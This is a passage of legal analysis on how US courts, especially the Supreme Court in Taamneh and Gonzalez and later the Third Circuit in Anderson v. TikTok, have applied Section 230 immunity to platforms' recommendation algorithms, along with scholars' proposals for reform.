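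This is a serious problem for any rule that removes immunity from "recommendations" in general, because the exception would cover almost every website. But this does not mean that the law must treat all rankings alike. A court could distinguish a chronological list, which uses no information about the viewer, from YouTube's suggestions, which depend on the viewer's watch history. It would then have to decide which side of the line search results fall on, since they often use some of the same information.

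The justices seemed reluctant to try. Thomas, whose 2020 statement had invited such a case, pressed Schnapper on why YouTube should be liable for an algorithm that treats ISIS videos just as it treats cooking videos. Justice Elena Kagan wondered whether Congress should address the problem instead, and said the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the internet". Dickinson quotes her and accepts that the Court's limited expertise is a reason to prefer small changes to large ones. Her doubt also weakens his case for reform by courts, because he had criticised Congress for the same lack of expertise.

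### What aiding and abetting requires

The Court decided both cases on May 18, 2023. Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court in *Taamneh*. His reasoning depends on a 2016 amendment to the ATA. The amendment allows suits against anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance" to a person who commits an act of international terrorism. Congress named *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) as the model for applying those words. In that case, a woman who lived with a burglar kept his accounts, prepared letters of sale for stolen goods and falsified tax returns. He killed a doctor during a break-in, and the court held her liable for the death although she was not there.

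*Halberstam* requires that someone commit a wrongful act that causes injury, that the defendant be generally aware of playing a role in wrongdoing, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assist the wrong. According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), Thomas read these requirements in light of the older common law and concluded that they describe conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in another person's wrong. A carrier who delivers mail that happens to help a criminal does not participate in this sense. A plaintiff who can show little of either knowledge or assistance must show more of the other.

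Thomas then concluded that helping ISIS in general was not enough for liability, because the statute covers injuries from particular acts of terrorism. He left open the possibility that a defendant could be liable if its help were so systematic that it amounted to assisting everything the group does, as in *Halberstam*.

The Taamnehs met the first two requirements, because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they were playing some part in its activities. Their case failed on the third. The family argued that the algorithms went beyond passive aid because they matched ISIS content with the people most likely to want it. In a passage reproduced on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Thomas called the algorithms "merely part of that infrastructure" and said they appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content". They matched any content with any user likely to view it, so ISIS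 got the same service as everyone else.

After Thomas set the algorithms aside, the family's remaining claim was mostly that the companies had failed to act. Such a claim required an especially strong showing of both assistance and intent, and the family made neither showing. They did not allege that Masharipov had used the platforms to plan the attack, and they identified no duty to cut off customers who use a communications service for illegal ends. Their theory would also have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world. A separate allegation that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS failed because the complaint did not say how much money Google had shared.

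The ruling on algorithms depends on what the family alleged. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote a short concurrence, apparently to emphasise that the decision was very narrow (Reason, 2023). A plaintiff might have a better argument against a company that deliberately tuned its software to favour extremist videos, but would still have to connect the company to a particular attack.

*Taamneh* also helps distinguish *Force* from *Backpage*, which the authorship test could not do. Thomas's distinction between ordinary service and culpable participation would probably separate the two cases, since only Backpage allegedly went out of its way to help the wrongdoers. Dickinson does not make this comparison, but it supports his view that ordinary law can sort such cases better than the authorship test.

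### Why the Court sent Gonzalez back

The Court disposed of *Gonzalez* in a three-page unsigned opinion. According to Covington's *The US Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family's lawyer had conceded that their allegations were materially identical to those in *Taamneh*. Most of their complaint therefore failed for the same reasons. The justices declined to apply Section 230 to a complaint that appeared to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief", as quoted in Reason. They vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Taamneh*. Howe (2023), in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*, took this as a hint that the suit was unlikely to survive.

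The Court thus neither approved nor rejected the Ninth Circuit's view of recommendations. Because it vacated the judgment, Christen's ruling on Section 230 no longer counted as precedent, but older decisions such as *Dyroff* still bound courts in the Ninth Circuit.

Dickinson concludes that when the Court interprets Section 230, it will write on "a completely blank slate". It could endorse the prevailing view, adjust it or replace it. He thinks the justices' preference for reading the text closely could support sweeping change, while the long reliance on broad immunity weighs against it. Christen had written that her court was "not writing on a blank slate". Both were right, because precedent constrained her in a way that it would not constrain the Supreme Court.

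### Tort law as a backstop

Dickinson also finds reassurance in how the two cases ended. Section 230 is only a defence, so a plaintiff who defeats it must still show that the company broke the law, and neither family could. The common-law protection for conduits would also remain. He calls these limits an "anti-liability backstop" and predicts that "floodgates will not burst" even if the Court sharply narrowed the immunity.

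*Taamneh* supports this prediction. The justices were interpreting one statute, but they relied on general principles of aiding and abetting. They warned that the family's theory would make "any sort of communications provider liable for any sort of wrongdoing" by its customers. In *The long reach of Taamneh*, Keller (2023), a Stanford researcher and former Google lawyer, expects the decision to influence cases far beyond terrorism, because liability under many other laws also depends on what a platform knew and how much it helped. The companies also won without going through discovery.

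But Keller also calls the Taamnehs' claim unusually weak. The link between a recommendation on YouTube and a shooting in Istanbul was remote, and the gunman appears not to have used Twitter at all. Causation is much easier to show under other laws, such as copyright, where displaying the work can itself be the harm. A negligence claim like the one in *Armslist* does not require conscious participation in a crime, and little in *Taamneh* concerns such claims.

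As a backstop, tort law is weakest in defamation, the field Section 230 was written for. Without the immunity, Zeran could have sued AOL as a distributor, and the heckler's veto would return. Copyright law, which Section 230 does not cover, already works roughly this way. Keller reports that platforms often remove whatever a notice identifies, and that politicians have used false copyright notices to try to suppress material about corruption charges. Dickinson's rule against making platforms review every complaint would prevent much of this, but it would have to come from Section 230, not tort law.

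Even successful defences can take a long time. The Gonzalez family first sued in June 2016, and the Supreme Court sent their case back almost seven years later. In *Taamneh*, the Ninth Circuit had ruled for the family, so the companies had to win a reversal at the Supreme Court. Google can afford litigation this long, but Keller points to Veoh, a video site that went bankrupt despite winning a copyright case much like YouTube's. This is the same procedural objection that Goldman raises, and it still applies after *Taamneh*.

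Keller also worries about how the Court described the platforms. Thomas portrayed them as passive and largely indifferent to what users posted, although by 2017 they were already screening some uploads. Future plaintiffs may argue that a company that actively moderates has given up the protection that passive platforms received in *Taamneh*. Within weeks, music publishers suing Twitter over copyright had alleged that the company was not "content neutral". Keller thinks such arguments should fail because the deciding fact was that the companies did nothing special for ISIS. Platforms would still have to pay lawyers to defeat them, and a small platform might decide that it was cheaper to moderate less.

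## Anderson v. TikTok and the rulings since: is a recommendation the platform's own speech?

In *Taamneh*, Thomas described social media platforms as largely passive. A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described them as more like newspaper editors. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws meant to make large platforms carry users' posts regardless of viewpoint. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed, and she gave Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage as examples. She did not address Section 230 or algorithms that respond only to how users behave online.

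The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the challenges to the laws as a whole. Three justices regarded Kagan's discussion of feeds as nonbinding, as Huddleston notes in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*. But within two months, the Third Circuit relied on that discussion to deny TikTok immunity.

### The Blackout Challenge

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video, one of many that encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out and to post a recording. She tried it and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued for negligence and defective design, among other claims. Her complaint alleged that the video reached Nylah through the For You Page, a feed that TikTok's algorithm fills using each person's age, past activity and other data. It also alleged that TikTok knew that the challenge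 was spreading, that its algorithm was sending the videos to children, and that several children had already died. A federal trial judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the case under Section 230 in 2022.

In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.*, Judge Shwartz (2024) reversed most of that ruling. Section 230 protects a service only against suits over information provided by someone else. Under *Moody*, a platform that curates other people's posts is engaged in its own expression, and she wrote that "it follows that doing so amounts to first-party speech under § 230, too". TikTok's recommendation of the video was therefore TikTok's own speech, and Anderson could sue over it.

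The holding has limits. TikTok had conceded that the algorithm in the complaint was indistinguishable from those in *Moody*, so the court did not have to decide which algorithms produce speech. Shwartz thought TikTok might have looked more like a repository than a promoter if Nylah had found the video by searching. She left any claims that did not depend on the algorithm to the trial judge, and Anderson's own lawyers accepted that Section 230 might well cover the initial hosting. Shwartz also acknowledged that *Force* and *Dyroff* had reached the opposite conclusion, but both came before *Moody*. The full Third Circuit declined to rehear the case, and TikTok did not take it to the Supreme Court.

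### Whose speech was it?

Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, objects that a constitutional right to arrange other people's posts does not make those posts the platform's own. He calls the Constitution and the statute "two different realms of law". The First Amendment protects a newspaper's editorial judgment in printing a reader's letter, but the reader still wrote the letter. At common law the newspaper could be liable for the letter because it had chosen to print it. Section 230 removes that liability online. On this view *Moody* helps TikTok, because it treats curating a feed as something publishers do.

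Shwartz granted in a footnote that TikTok's speech "captures certain third-party speech", but she answered that selecting and presenting material is still speech. Her answer doesn't show that the video itself became TikTok's speech. A recommendation conveys the platform's message that a user will like a video, and delivers the video. Only the message is TikTok's, and it would have harmed nobody without the video. In *Force*, Katzmann had found a similar message in Facebook's friend suggestions, but he would have left its video recommendations immune.

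Shwartz also quoted Justice Thomas's July 2024 complaint that platforms claim full responsibility for their websites when they want constitutional protection and disclaim it when they face liability. The complaint has some force as a matter of fairness. But Congress may give statutory immunity to someone who also has constitutional rights, and it did so in Section 230(c)(2), which protects a service's own decisions to remove posts.

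Even some who welcomed the result disliked the court's reasoning. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wished the court had relied on "careful Section 230 reasoning" instead (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*).

Judge Matey, who wrote separately in *Anderson*, came closer to providing it. He distinguished "publisher" from "distributor", as the judges in *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* had. On that reading, TikTok would be immune for hosting the videos, but not for continuing to distribute them or recommending them to children once it knew they were causing deaths. He avoided the phrase "first-party speech" because it mixes up the statutory and constitutional meanings of "speech".

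Matey also argued that the statute's definition of protected services, which had favoured Facebook in *Force*, confers no immunity because it defines a different term. He is right about the definition itself, but it would be odd for Congress to extend protection to companies that pick and choose content and then leave those choices unprotected.

### A new reason not to moderate

Huddleston, a technology policy specialist at the Cato Institute, thinks *Anderson* could bring back the problem that *Stratton Oakmont* created. Huddleston argues that if a platform now loses its immunity when it curates by algorithm, platforms will either curate less or refuse to promote anything that might lead to a lawsuit. A cautious company might stop recommending religious material in case someone called it extremist, or videos about healthy eating in case someone blamed them for an eating disorder. Small companies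 would find the legal costs hardest to bear, even in cases they eventually won.

Her argument sometimes treats removing posts and recommending them as the same activity, although *Anderson* concerned recommendations and paragraph (c)(2) still protects removals. But Shwartz's reasoning gives Huddleston more support than that difference suggests. Shwartz described TikTok's expression as deciding which videos to include *or exclude*, and she noted that an algorithm may count as speech only if a platform's own standards govern its choices. A company that tells its software to demote dangerous stunts is applying such standards, but one whose software serves whatever holds a child's attention may not be. If courts follow that distinction, the second company has the better claim to immunity, which is perverse in a case about a child's death.

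### Courts that have ruled the other way

The Fourth Circuit faced a similar question in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms*. In June 2015, Dylann Roof murdered nine people at Mother Emanuel AME Church in Charleston, South Carolina. M.P., the daughter of the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, was present when Roof killed her father (Fourth Circuit, 2025). She sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had directed Roof towards white supremacist content (Walker, 2026).

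Judge Barbara Keenan upheld the dismissal of the suit. She wrote that M.P.'s claims attacked how the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child*, 2025). The claims therefore treated Facebook as the publisher of that content. Her ruling came after *Moody* and gave the same answer as the *Force* majority.

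Judge Allison Jones Rushing dissented in part, making a point much like Katzmann's. M.P. had also alleged that Facebook recommended extremist groups to Roof, and Rushing considered a suggestion to join a group or connect with another user to be "Facebook's own speech". According to MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*, the majority replied that the complaint did not allege that Facebook had recommended any specific hate group, or that Roof had joined one because of a referral. That resolves M.P.'s allegation but leaves open how the court would treat a better-supported one. Rushing's position is easier to defend than the Third Circuit's, because Facebook composes the message "join this group", whereas a recommended video is mostly somebody else's work.

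In *Patterson v. Meta Platforms* (July 2025), a New York appeals court reached the same result as Keenan. The case arose from the 2022 shooting in which a white gunman killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket, and the plaintiffs argued that several platforms' algorithms had addicted and radicalised him. The court voted three to two to dismiss the claims. The majority followed *Force* and *M.P.*, and added that the plaintiffs would lose under *Anderson* too, because the First Amendment would protect the recommendations if they were the platforms' own speech.

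Relying on *Anderson* creates a problem for plaintiffs, because using *Moody* to get past Section 230 also means describing the defendant's conduct as protected expression. The protection is not absolute, and *Moody* concerned a state's power to dictate what a feed contains, not a company's liability for an injury. But Huddleston expects most such claims to fail. She cites the Supreme Court's rejection of a California law restricting sales of violent video games, and the dismissal of claims that an Ozzy Osbourne song had incited a teenager's suicide. A video that urges viewers to copy a dangerous act is a stronger basis for liability than a song, although TikTok itself did not urge anyone to do anything.

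On October 6, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear M.P.'s case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). Such a refusal sets no precedent, and the Court had a practical reason to refuse. As Meta (2025) told the justices, the Fourth Circuit had also held that the complaint failed under South Carolina law, so M.P. might have won on Section 230 and still lost her case.

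Some judges on the Ninth Circuit would now narrow the immunity. In April 2026, Judges Marsha Berzon and Ryan Nelson each wrote a concurrence in *Doe v. Meta Platforms* that would tie "publisher" to traditional publishing. Berzon had already asked for reconsideration in *Gonzalez*. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, whom Calvert quotes, think this reading would leave algorithms tailored to individual preferences outside Section 230. Calvert replies that older ideas of publishing fit modern technology poorly. That may be a good reason for Congress to update the law, but it is a weak reason for a court to read a 1996 statute as if Congress had written it recently.

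### The addiction suits

Most of the current litigation concerns how platforms are designed rather than a single video. Thousands of families, school districts and state officials have argued that Meta, TikTok, Google and others designed their services to keep young people using them compulsively. In October 2024, a federal judge in northern California used Section 230 to narrow the design claims while letting others continue.

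Plaintiffs have done better since. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit let suits against companies including Meta and TikTok go ahead despite the companies' Section 230 argument, according to KPRC AM 950's *Appeals Court Allows Social Media Safety Lawsuits To Proceed* (2026). That ruling does not establish that the companies did anything unlawful. But in a separate case in Los Angeles, a young woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to what other people had posted and not to the platforms.

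Meta's argument is strong against a claim that its feed showed someone harmful posts, but weaker against a claim about features such as endless scrolling or late-night notifications, which keep people on an app whatever the posts contain. Nobody would scroll if there were no posts, but if that were enough for immunity, Section 230 would cover nearly everything a platform does, because almost any harm involving a social network depends on posts in the same way.

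The Supreme Court has another opportunity to settle the question. Nevada's courts allowed the state's attorney general to pursue claims that Meta designed its services to addict young users. In August 2026 Meta asked the Court to review that ruling, as MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reports. Meta relies on both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Dickinson predicted in 2025 that the Court would soon interpret Section 230, but it had not done so when Calvert wrote in June 2026.

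### Where Dickinson stands

Dickinson cites *Anderson* twice in his 2025 history without endorsing its reasoning. In one footnote he pairs it with the October 2024 addiction ruling to show that courts disagree about algorithms that select and organise posts. In the other he lists it among lawsuits still testing the law. He writes that courts "are beginning to recognize the error" of reading the immunity so broadly, but doesn't cite *Anderson* as an example. The abstract of his handbook chapter, *Section 230 and Social Media Immunity*, which the torts scholar Robinette posted online, mentions neither *Anderson* nor first-party speech.

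The best evidence of what Dickinson might think is *Beyond Social Media Analogues* (Dickinson 2024), an essay published before either *Moody* or *Anderson*. It considers the Florida and Texas laws, which were then before the Supreme Court. Lower courts had been asking whether a platform is more like a parade, whose organisers may choose who marches, or a shopping mall, which a state may require to admit people handing out leaflets. Dickinson thought the question unhelpful because platforms perform many functions, and each needs its own analysis. In his view, a feed looks something like a newspaper or a parade, while users' personal pages look more like a public square.

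Two remarks in the essay are in tension with *Anderson*. Dickinson observed that platforms make almost all their moderation decisions by algorithm "to maximize views and clicks—not manually to express a message". He also thought that readers attribute posts to the people who wrote them, not to the platform's owner. If so, the For You Page is more a way to hold users' attention than a statement by TikTok, and calling it speech misses what is objectionable about it. The essay's main warning also applies, because Shwartz interpreted a liability statute using a concept developed to limit government power. But Dickinson was writing about the First Amendment, and he allowed that feeds resemble things the Court protects as expression, so these passages don't establish that he rejects *Anderson*.

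Dickinson's reading of "publisher" is closer to Matey's, since he too thinks Congress most likely had the common-law distinction in mind. But Matey would let Anderson sue TikTok for keeping the videos up once it knew of the deaths, while Dickinson's content-moderation test bars claims that would require a service to review users' posts, regardless of what the service knew. The table applies that test to Anderson's claims, which Dickinson has not done.

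| Claim against TikTok | *Anderson* majority | Judge Matey | Dickinson's 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting the videos | Left to the trial judge | Barred | Barred |
| Keeping them up after learning of deaths | Left to the trial judge | May proceed | Barred |
| Recommending them to Nylah | May proceed | May proceed, given what TikTok allegedly knew | Depends on what TikTok should have done instead |

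Anderson's claim would probably fail under Dickinson's test if her complaint is that TikTok should have kept Blackout Challenge videos out of her daughter's feed, because TikTok would have had to identify those videos. TikTok could have complied without looking at any videos if the complaint is instead that it should not have run a personalised feed for ten-year-olds. Its algorithm allegedly used age already. This would also be a much smaller change than switching off Facebook's newsfeed for everyone, and so closer to removing Snapchat's speed filter in *Lemmon*. The complaint, as Shwartz quotes it, called the algorithm defective because it "recommended" and "promoted" the challenge, which is nearer to the first version. Anderson might therefore have done worse under Dickinson's test than she did in the Third Circuit, unless her lawyers had framed the case differently.

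The two approaches differ even more over defamation. Suppose TikTok recommends a video that libels someone. Under *Anderson*'s logic the recommendation is TikTok's own speech, so the victim could get past Section 230. Dickinson's test would bar the suit, because TikTok could protect itself only by checking the truth of everything it promotes. But his test would help many plaintiffs in the addiction cases. A company can change its notifications without reading any posts, so it would not matter whether a user was addicted to the app or to its content.

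### Changing the statute one technology at a time

Congress could settle these questions, and members have proposed dozens of amendments. Soon after *Force*, Representative Tom Malinowski introduced the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, which would have removed immunity for amplifying content that leads to civil rights violations or international terrorism. The bill might have helped the *Force* families, but it would not have helped Tawainna Anderson, because her claims concerned product safety and negligence.

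That gap illustrates Dickinson's objection to narrow amendments. He accepts that they can correct egregious cases, as Congress did for sex trafficking in 2018, but says "they are not a long-term solution" because hybrid wrongs take many forms. He is harsher about bills that threaten technology companies with the loss of immunity to win concessions on something else. The Biased Algorithm Deterrence Act, for example, would have withdrawn immunity over posts that a platform displayed in anything but chronological order. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have withdrawn it for claims involving generative AI. Dickinson argues that Congress should give the immunity to every internet company if it is good policy and eliminate it if it is not.

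This last argument is too simple. Immunity may be good policy for message boards and bad policy for personalised feeds, and his own test would give a company immunity against some claims but not others. He makes a better point when he argues that immunity should depend on what a claim would require of a company, not on the technology involved. A ban on immunity for "algorithms" would apply to spam filters as well as the For You Page.

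Dickinson has since widened the argument beyond the internet. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he criticises the habit of answering each new technology with a new statute and warns that the larger danger lies in "what we might do in response", though he concedes that new laws are sometimes sensible. When he presented the paper at the University of Texas, its subtitle was "Why Old Tools Govern New Technologies Best", according to his publication list. His 2024 essay, by contrast, urged courts to craft new doctrines because social media defies analogy. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since the doctrine he found most promising in 2024 was the old law of common carriers, which makes railways and telephone companies serve everyone. But he has not explained how a judge should decide whether an old doctrine suits a new technology or rests on a misleading analogy.

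Full repeal would at least treat every technology alike. Huddleston reports a potential bipartisan effort in Congress to let Section 230 expire. She would prefer that Congress state clearly that the immunity covers algorithms, but she doubts it would and fears that reopening the statute would lead both parties to cut it back. She instead hopes the Supreme Court will secure the immunity, while Dickinson hopes the Court will narrow it.
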